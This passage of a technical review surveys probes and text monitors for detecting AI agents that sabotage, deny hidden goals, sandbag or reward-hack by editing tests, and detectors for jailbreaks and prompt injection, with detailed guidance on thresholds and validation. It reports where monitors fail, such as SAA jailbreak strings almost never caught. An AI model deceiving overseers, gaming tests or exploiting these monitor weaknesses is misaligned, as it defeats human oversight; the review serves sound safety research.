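Sol's zeros arose because more than 1% of the harmless steps received the maximum score, either from Sol itself or because its provider blocked the request, which the researchers counted as a maximum score. No threshold could therefore keep false alarms at 1%. With 5% false alarms allowed, both commercial monitors beat the probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and Sol narrowly beat it on Kimi K3. The probe's clearest advantages are therefore its performance at low false positive rates and its lower cost, since it reuses the agent's activations and processes only a short extra exchange at each step.

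On the agent tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues set every threshold using harmless steps from the same test, which guarantees the intended false positive rate. An operator would have to choose the threshold beforehand. They tested thresholds chosen this way outside the agent tasks, on answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions, using thresholds set on FIBS to flag 5% of honest replies. On Qwen models from 9B to 397B, the axial probe caught at least 86% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. On the 2B model, the same procedure flagged most honest answers.

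Even a false-alarm rate that really is 1% per step can be too high. Honest BashArena runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged 78 steps, so if false alarms were independent, 54% of honest runs would contain at least one ($1 - 0.99^{78}$). False alarms probably cluster in a few difficult runs, which would lower this share, but an operator who stopped every flagged agent would still interrupt many honest runs. The researchers expect false positives to be a challenge in real deployments.

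### More data and larger models

Training on more of FIBS improved the agent results. The researchers compared training sets of 3,000 to 153,000 examples on three large models. Between 39,000 and 153,000 examples, AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose for all 12 combinations of probe and model, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. Most of these gains were small. On Qwen3.5-397B they ranged from 0.003 to 0.010, while the neural-network probe on Kimi K3 gained 0.175.

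With 39,000 examples, training on 28 FIBS families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.005. In Checkervarty's study, by contrast, the kinds of conversation in the training data largely determined how well a probe worked. Variety may have mattered less here because most FIBS families share the added question and short reply, so even half of them cover the format used in the test.

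Larger agents were easier to monitor. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 14% of positive steps on Qwen3.5 2B and 75% on Qwen3.5 27B. A small model may lose track of what it did earlier in a long transcript, in which case its activations cannot show that "No." is false.

Results on held-out FIBS examples poorly predicted which probe would work best on a particular agent. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the axial probe had a validation AUROC of 0.999, while the linear probes averaged 0.969. But on that model's SHADE-Arena runs, at a 1% false positive rate, the linear ensemble caught 46% of positive steps and the axial probe caught 30%. On Kimi K3's runs, the axial probe did better, catching 61% to the linear ensemble's 16%.

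### Instructions, reasoning and the wording of the question

All the sabotage in these tests followed explicit instructions in the agent's system prompt. Luikham's comparison of instructed and spontaneous lies suggests that the results may not apply to agents that misbehave on their own initiative. The instructions may also have favoured the probes over the text monitors, because the agent's activations can carry information from the system prompt, which the monitors did not see. The control steps before the start of the side task only partly address this.

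The tests are also skewed toward sabotage with a clear starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out 12 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios because their side tasks were hard to label step by step, and they excluded every side-task run in which the judge found no suspicious step. In one remaining scenario, about allocating money, Kimi K3 completed the side task in 24 of 25 runs, but the judge identified a starting step in only four. The results therefore mostly omit agents that spread a harmful bias over many ordinary-looking decisions.

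Only 5.5% of the training examples contain reasoning, the working notes that many current models write before they act. For Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, the chat template normally removes the reasoning from earlier turns before the probe reads the transcript. Keeping it lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron model, which left two probe designs indistinguishable from chance. AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.08 on the middle-sized model and changed little on the largest.

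The wording of the added question mattered most for the smallest agents. For the three large agents tested on both benchmarks, it mattered more on BashArena. BashArena runs are longer, and many of the legitimate tasks involve changing security settings or reading sensitive files, so honest work can look like sabotage. Asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not request produced too many false positives there. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions on the test transcripts and instead used "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" for the BashArena results.

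On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe beat the text monitor's AUROC of 0.976 with the more specific question, which raised probe AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the design. With the general question, the best probe would have scored about 0.95 at most. The evidence from Kimi K3 is stronger because the EFC and axial probes stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 with all three questions.

The specific question does not name the side task, so an operator could use it. But it matches this kind of test unusually well. An agent that exceeded its permissions to finish the user's task could truthfully deny having worked towards a hidden side task, and a falsehood probe would have nothing to detect.

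### Models trained to hide a goal

A text monitor can in principle detect sabotage from an agent's actions. It has no such evidence when a model with a hidden goal denies having one, because an honest model could give the same answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on this problem a few months earlier and reached a mostly negative conclusion. Its tests use direct questions in a chat, so they are more relevant to auditing a model before deployment than to monitoring an agent at work.

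The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models on seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing mathematics questions. The models discussed the behaviour in their private reasoning but denied it in their answers. They might have learned to give the denial without holding any belief that contradicted it, so for three of the seven kinds, Cooney and colleagues checked whether the belief also affected tasks unlike those used in training. For example, a model that secretly assumed the user was female should use feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. The two base models trained on gender showed the intended assumption in 60% and 78% of such cases.

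The detectors had worked well on lies that models were instructed to tell. The table compares the detectors' median results on those lies and on the trained models' denials.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden goals | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a "did you lie?" follow-up | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
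| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the private reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is inflated because the researchers kept only lies that were recognisable in the reasoning.

Part of the decline comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat replies. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, although its yes-or-no decisions were close to chance. The way a threshold is set can also inflate a published result. An earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had reportedly caught at least 96% of instructed lies at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated it, they found a discrepancy in how the released code set its threshold, and after correcting it the figure was 73%.

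The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret as an instruction, with no extra training. The first probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did poorly, so this kind of lie was already hard for them to detect. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the change in weights caused its decline on the trained models.

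Hollinsworth and colleagues tested FIBS probes on seven of these models, one for each behaviour, after retraining the probes on each model's activations. They compared lies about a model's own goal with honest denials of goals it did not have. After they removed the private reasoning and added a follow-up question, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94 on four models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 on the model that failed mathematics questions on purpose.

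In the closest comparison with the earlier study, the median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The two evaluations differed in training data, questions and base models. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers, so the more complex design accounts for roughly half of the gap or more. The transcripts given to the axial probe also still included the reasoning, which revealed the hidden goal and may have made the lies easier to detect.

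FIBS probes are thus clearly better than the earlier ones at ranking these lies, but they still miss many. At a 2% false positive rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies across the seven models and an eighth that the researchers trained. A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers. This method's median AUROC of 0.91 matched the axial probe's, and it caught 39% of lies. The probe's advantage over the model's own report on agent tasks therefore does not extend to hidden goals.

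Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have failed on the mathematics model because the model does not believe it has a hidden goal when the transcript contains only a question about that goal. When they first gave the model a mathematics problem and left its answer in the transcript, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the model's later denial then contradicted its earlier answer, which made the case more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the AUROC rose because the belief became active or because the input was more familiar.

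The probe's results on the eighth model depended heavily on context. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional provider of computing services and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. One line in the system prompt told the model which kind of user it was serving. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials on the business plan, at a 2% false positive rate, but flagged 2% of the same kind of denial on the free plan. The free-plan result may be correct, since the model has no such goal in that context. But an auditor who tested only that plan would conclude that the model was honest and miss what it does with business customers.

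### Reward hacking by coding agents

A coding agent can also cheat without any secret goal. In reward hacking, it satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended work, for example by changing the tests its program has to pass. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares probes that detect this with simpler methods that look only at the code or text. The table gives AUROC separately for tasks where the model could edit the tests and tasks where it could only read them.

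| Detector | Tests editable | Tests read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Probe applied during code generation | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Probe applied afterwards | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Classifier on 22 features of the code | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Classifier on word frequencies | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-8B asked to judge | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Check for edited tests | 0.920 | 0.500 |

The probes did very well, but so did the classifier that used code features, such as how many expected outputs appear literally in the program. Most of the cheating in this test was evidently visible in the finished code. If the probe had been compared only with the language model, its advantage on editable tests would have looked very large. A probe that works during generation could still be useful, because it can flag cheating before the agent runs the program.

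*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trains an encoder to detect reward hacking from a record of the agent's whole run, and finds that it depends heavily on the agent's reasoning. With the reasoning included, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate. It caught only 9% on transcripts without the agent's own text. A new encoder trained on such transcripts caught 23%, so the tool calls and terminal output contained some evidence of hacking, but much less than the reasoning did.

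FIBS probes on small Nemotron models had the reverse problem, since they had seen little reasoning in training and got worse when it was present. Providers and chat templates differ in whether they keep reasoning, so a developer who changes this setting needs to test the monitor again, even if the agent and its tasks stay the same.

### Whether an agent needs a tool

Probes can also help with ordinary decisions, such as whether an agent should call a tool. Agents often call tools for questions they could answer themselves, which wastes time and money. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a task needs a tool, using six Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one.

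The tasks covered calculations that may be too large to do unaided, facts the model may not know, and procedures with many steps. Each probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The probes were each trained on 900 tasks and had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 other tasks from the same 15 environments. Their AUROCs were still 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty, so they did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

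Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on this knowledge. The probes do show that the activations contain the relevant information, but some of it may be obvious from the prompt. For example, multiplying two very large numbers clearly calls for a calculator, and the activations will reflect the size of the numbers whether or not the model has any estimate of its own ability.

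The practical test, which does not depend on this interpretation, used the probe's output to begin each reply with a statement that the model could answer directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Asking the models to reason first about whether to call a tool worked much worse for some of them. It reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described a tool call without making one. On Search-o1, a more realistic search task, the probe-based system made up to 56% fewer calls with no loss of accuracy.

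These probes make one decision from a prompt, so they avoid most of the difficulties of a long transcript. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, tried to detect when an agent was repeating itself, drifting off the task or stuck. Their best probe had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.84, but it was trained on only 35 approximately labeled examples, and they used the same score to choose its layer from four candidates. They describe the work as a feasibility study.

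Good results with probes do not guarantee good results with dictionaries. Sun and colleagues' probes and those trained on FIBS read raw activations, and earlier comparisons found that classifiers on dictionary latents usually transferred less well than those on raw activations. Gong and colleagues linked a few transcoder features to the decision to call a tool, but only on short coding prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite AuditBench, a 2026 test of methods for finding hidden behaviour, in which an automated auditor did no better when given access to a model's internals.

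## What validation on deployment-like data requires

The agent tests come closest to real use, but even they leave out steps that an operator cannot skip. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds on the agent tasks using harmless steps from the test itself. A developer who wants to rely on a finding in deployment has to fix such choices first and then test them on inputs like those the model will receive. The results so far suggest this procedure:

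1. State what the finding claims and which inputs it covers.
2. Collect real or realistic inputs that differ in length, number of turns, tools and language.
3. Score the unchanged finding on them, threshold included, before refitting anything.
4. Score a method that reads only the text on the same inputs.
5. Repeat causal tests, such as steering the model or disabling components, on the same inputs.
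6. Report the result for the worst group of inputs as well as the average.
7. Repeat the tests after every update to the model.

### Stating the claim

A claim such as "this probe detects prompt injection" is underspecified. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists eight things that a claim about an agent monitor must specify. The table illustrates them with Gao's main test, which uses AgentDojo, a benchmark where an attacker hides instructions in the data a tool returns to an agent.

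| Part of the claim | What it specifies | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict | The agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | What a text-only method may read | Everything visible up to the tool's reply |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the activations | Just after the tool's reply, before the agent acts |
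| Unit | What counts as one false alarm | One case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The competing text-only method | Word patterns, tool names and forecasts by a larger language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | Separate safe cases |
| Cost | The price of monitoring and of false alarms | Computing cost partly measured, human review not measured |

Gao also distinguishes three levels of claim. *Representation accessibility* requires only that a probe rank held-out cases well. *Restricted predictive value* also requires the activations to improve on a strong text-only method given the same information, by more than chance would explain. *Alarm-policy validity* also requires a threshold fixed beforehand to stay within its false-alarm limit on new data and catch enough unsafe cases. An AUROC alone supports only the lowest level. Testing whether it helps to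 stop the agent after an alarm requires a separate experiment.

The text-only comparison matters because a frozen model computes its activations from the text it reads, so they cannot contain information that is absent from that text. A probe may still extract the information with less compute or more accurately than a separate classifier. A weak text classifier makes the probe's advantage look large. The comparison is also unfair if the two methods see different text, as they did in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests.

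### Collecting realistic inputs

The most realistic inputs are ones that users have already sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI reuses them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI removed identifying information from conversations with earlier ChatGPT models, cut each conversation after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. A developer could run a frozen probe or dictionary on the same conversations, though only the last reply would be on-policy, because an older model would have written the earlier ones.

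A random sample of traffic may contain too few of the inputs on which monitors tend to fail. If 1% of a model's conversations are very long, a sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of them. The developer can instead draw 300 long and 300 short conversations and weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If the monitor flags 20% of harmless long conversations and 1% of harmless short ones, its overall false positive rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.19%. However, a user who has only long conversations would have about one in five of their harmless conversations flagged.

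Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files, websites and databases that change. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network access. A third model, shown a real and a simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

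Replayed conversations also look less like tests than standard evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each standard evaluation as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. If a model represents that it is being tested, a probe trained on artificial scenarios could rely on that representation and fail on real traffic.

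### Thresholds on real users' prompts

When a detector is frozen for testing, its threshold has to be frozen too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four chat models. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to real users' prompts from two public collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. The table shows the results for a linear probe, with detection averaged over 12 attack families. The last column shows results after they reset the threshold using ToxicChat.

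| Chat model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The false alarm rate was two to five times the intended one. This may be partly because the probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts scored unusually low and the threshold came out too low. The new thresholds reduced false alarms on held-out ToxicChat prompts to between 2.8% and 5.2%, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. At a limit of 1%, it caught only 19% to 42%.

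The first step is to score the probe with its threshold frozen, which shows what an operator would have experienced. The second is to reset the threshold, which shows how much detection the limit allows. The last is to refit the probe's direction, the control described earlier.

Even the recalibrated averages include near-total failures. One family of attacks, SAA, adds a specially chosen string to a harmful request. The probe caught at most 0.2% of these attacks on three of the models. A text-only check that flags improbable strings caught all of them on three models and a quarter on Vicuna, although it did much worse than the probe on average across families. A developer who skipped the text-only check would have missed an easy way to catch the attacks that the probe missed most often.

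Detectors can also miss harmful requests in other languages. A second detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.90 for harmful requests translated into Zulu but caught only 3.4% of them. A detector can score most harmful prompts above harmless ones and still miss them if its threshold is too high. When MTK's threshold on Llama-2 was lowered, its false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, but the share of SAA attacks it caught rose from 11% to 100%, because the attacks had nearly identical scores just below the original threshold.

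The developer also has to repeat causal tests on deployment-like inputs. Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector was much less reliable in long support tasks than on coding prompts. A useful test compares the intervention with a random one of equal size, as Gong and colleagues did, and reports its effect separately for each group of inputs.

### False alarms per task and the number of safe tasks needed

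An operator pays for false alarms by the task, because one alarm is enough to stop an agent or call in a person. If a monitor flags a harmless step with probability $p$, and a task has $n$ independent steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$P(\text{false alarm in the task}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 5\%$ and ten steps, this is $1 - 0.95^{10} = 40.1\%$. Keeping the rate for the whole task at 5% requires a rate per step of $1 - 0.95^{1/10}$, or about 0.5%. The honest BashArena runs described earlier averaged 78 steps, which would require about 0.07% per step.

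The false-alarm rate per step does not determine the rate per task, because steps in the same task are rarely independent. With ten steps per task and a 5% rate per step, the rate per task can range from 5%, if all the false alarms fall in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no two fall in the same task. Gao avoids this problem by setting the threshold on the highest score from each safe task.

How many safe tasks this takes depends on the false-alarm limit. Let $t$ be the score that exactly 5% of all safe tasks would exceed, so that any threshold at or above $t$ respects a 5% limit. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ safe tasks. The threshold is too low only if all $m$ tasks scored below $t$. Each does so with probability 0.95, so for independent tasks the probability of this error is $0.95^m$. To be 95% confident, the developer needs this to be at most 5%.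 For a general limit $\alpha$ and error probability $\delta$:

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With 58 tasks, the error probability is 5.1%, just too high. With 59 it is 4.8%, so 59 is the minimum.

| False-alarm limit per task | Minimum number of independent safe tasks, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
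| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In a test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of web agents, Gao had only 23 independent safe task templates for setting a monitor's alarm threshold. At 95% confidence, the lowest limit on the false-alarm rate that 23 templates can certify is about 12%. For a 10% limit, the error probability is $0.9^{23} = 8.9\%$, so the confidence is only 91%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, since "no false alarms" would be misleading for a monitor that was effectively switched off. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but AUROC doesn't measure whether there is enough data to set a threshold.

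With only these minimum numbers of safe cases, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest safe score, which can be stricter than the limit requires. In another of Gao's datasets, 69 safe cases were enough to certify a 5% limit, but only with the threshold at the highest score. The resulting monitor flagged just 0.7% of safe test cases, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the unsafe ones. With 100 safe cases, the developer can use the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

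The calculation does not guarantee a detection rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, a 2026 study of classifiers that may decline to decide, states the same condition separately for each class. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a fixed monitor misses at most 10% of unsafe tasks needs to test it on at least 29 unsafe tasks, and if the test has only 29, the monitor must catch all of them.

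### Gao's audit of agent monitors

Activations clearly helped on two of Gao's four datasets. On one, adding them to the text-only method raised the share of high-stakes prompts caught at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%. On the other, which involves predicting whether a model will refuse a request, adding them raised the share of refusals caught from 61% to 72%. Of the 969 test requests in the refusal dataset, 207 also appeared in the training set, but the gain on the other 762 was still 8 percentage points. Both datasets therefore support restricted predictive value.

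AgentDojo was a harder test because the monitor had to predict what an agent would do next. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. Gao fixed the probes and thresholds before collecting the test results. Seventy-five cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 of these had both.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% threshold | Unsafe cases caught, 5% threshold | False alarms, 10% threshold | Unsafe cases caught, 10% threshold |
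|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.786 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.803 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activation | 0.799 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activation averaged over the prompt | 0.922 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The averaged activation had the highest AUROC but the worst detection of the four monitors, catching nothing at the 5% threshold. Its AUROC is for single attempts and the other three are for whole cases, so the values are not directly comparable. But a developer who chose a monitor by AUROC would have picked this one.

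The other three monitors flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of safe cases, though their thresholds were meant to flag at most 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have had 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time. The two sets evidently differed, even though they came from the same benchmark and used the same agent. A mathematical guarantee about a threshold holds only if the new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, and here splitting the data by user task was enough to break that condition.

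The averages also hid differences between the benchmark's four groups of tasks. At the 5% threshold, every detection was in the group that uses the messaging program Slack. The text-only monitor's two false alarms were also in that group, so its false-alarm rate was 14% there and under 3% overall.

None of the four datasets supported alarm-policy validity. This result depends partly on Gao's own rules, which include catching at least 80% of unsafe cases, and another operator might accept a lower rate. The audit also has a single author and small samples. Zero detections in 38 unsafe cases are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, and Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases in advance.

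Treating ten attempts as one unit matters even more. It suits a system that retries failed tasks, but many agents run each task once. When Gao recalculated the results for the first attempt alone, the thresholds meant to flag 10% of safe cases flagged three of 34 for the text-only monitor and four for the combined one, close to the intended rate. This analysis came after the main results and used even fewer cases. The AgentDojo results show that a high AUROC and a carefully set threshold can both mislead, but not how often they do.

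### What a dictionary, a probe and a circuit each have to pass

A probe used as a monitor needs everything above: labelled cases, a fixed threshold, a text-only baseline and false alarms counted per task. A classifier built on a dictionary's latents has to pass the same tests. Researchers who use a dictionary to explain a model first need to measure the dictionary's reconstruction error on deployment-like text, separately for control tokens, tool outputs and late positions. Li and colleagues' results show that an average can hide large errors at control tokens.

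Researchers also need to check the labels on the new text, because good reconstruction does not validate them. They can sample passages where a latent is inactive or weakly, moderately or strongly active, and test whether someone who knows only the label can predict how active the latent is in each. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates how separate reconstruction quality and label accuracy are. In one dictionary design, ten times as much training data raised loss recovered from 97.2% to 97.7%, while the measure of feature absorption described earlier, where higher is worse, rose from 0.11 to 0.19.

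Validating a circuit requires suitable pairs of contrasting prompts, but no threshold. For deployment-like inputs, each pair should be a real conversation and a copy with only one relevant detail changed. Researchers should also cut every connection that the circuit does not include. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many studies instead keep all outgoing connections of the chosen components, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

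The circuit's output has to match the model's on many inputs. Wu and colleagues point out that agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence, because an incomplete circuit can match the model by coincidence. The inputs on which the circuit does worst are often more informative. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for such inputs in several older circuits. One was meant to explain how a model names the next parameter in a program's documentation. On one prompt, the full model correctly favoured "node", while the circuit favoured "file", a word from the prompt that supplied the replacement activations. Later work found that circuits often fail to transfer even between variants of one task.

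Researchers may not be able to find a complete circuit for a model's behavior on long agent transcripts. They can still test a weaker claim, such as that changing one activation direction changes the model's decision to call a tool, and make clear that they have shown only that.

### When the traffic is private

Independent researchers usually cannot obtain real deployment conversations. The main public substitute is WildChat, a million conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic. The error was at most a factor of about 11 for 95% of the predictions, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. But errors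 were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents. WildChat is also of little use for studying long conversations, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

The study compared rates of behaviour and did not test probes or dictionaries. Still, public chats are a sensible place to set a provisional threshold, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

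A developer's own sample has gaps too. The ChatGPT sample that Williams and colleagues used left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. It also left out business customers, programmatic access and the coding agent Codex, and many agents run on these services. A monitor could perform well on the sampled chats and badly on the excluded ones, and no analysis of the sample would reveal it. The developer could partly remedy this by running the test inside its own systems and publishing only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust its labels.

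Checkervarty suggests a check that requires no traffic. The developer lists the kinds of conversation a monitor should handle, generates examples of each, trains the monitor on one kind and tests it on the others. Poor transfer suggests that the monitor will need examples of every kind. The check will miss any kind of conversation the developer didn't list.

### Labels for rare events

The formula that gives 59 safe tasks also gives the sample size needed to find a rare event. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including an event that occurs in about one in 33,000 conversations (0.003%). A sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Even if one such failure appeared, a single case would be far too few to estimate how many a monitor would catch.

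Developers can search for rare events in conversations where those events are more likely. Researchers at OpenAI used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and these were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. That roughly halves the labelling work, but if one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, reviewers still have to read about 5,000 conversations for each violation they find. The method would also miss conversations in which the user is pleased because the model helped with something harmful.

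A developer can't estimate a monitor's miss rate by labelling only the conversations it flags. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a monitor flags 5,000 conversations, 600 of them harmful. Labelling all 5,000 would identify the false alarms and the 600 detections, but not the 400 misses. Those are among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.4 misses on average. The developer needs another way of selecting cases, such as a different monitor or users' reports, and has to correct for how it selected them. Williams and colleagues propose such a correction for future forecasts of rare failures. Another option is to insert known attacks into real conversations, which measures detection well but only for the attacks inserted.

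### Attackers and changing use

Every confidence statement above holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, and attackers deliberately choose inputs that don't. Past traffic contains only the attacks people tried before the monitor existed or before they knew how it worked. Testers who are paid to defeat the monitor can find weaknesses that a sample misses, and the effort they need is useful evidence of how hard it is to defeat. If they find no attack, that does not prove that none exists. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks that were not designed against the detectors, and still found families of attacks that the detectors almost never caught.

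Changing a monitor to catch one kind of attack can make it worse at catching others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling SAA attacks to MTK's stored examples for Llama-3, the share of SAA attacks it caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average detection rate on the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA attacks from 44% to 32% and the average for the other families from 47% to under 10%. A developer therefore has to rerun the whole test after each change, including the attacks that the monitor already caught.

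Ordinary use also changes. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may account for some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent traffic, but past conversations cannot include tools or abilities introduced later.

Operators can also watch for changes as they happen. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that compare incoming data with a baseline and raise an alarm when the distribution appears to have shifted. A more sensitive setting detects real changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Such a method can run on a monitor's scores without labels, but someone still has to label a fresh sample to find out whether a rise in flagged conversations comes from more attacks or from harmless users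 doing something new.

Frequent recalibration weakens the guarantee. If an operator sets a new threshold every week with 95% confidence each time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 thresholds is too low is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$. A model update is also a reason to repeat the test, since Duan's results show that further training can damage a probe even when its inputs stay the same. So is a change to the system prompt or chat template, which can alter the activations even if the weights don't change.
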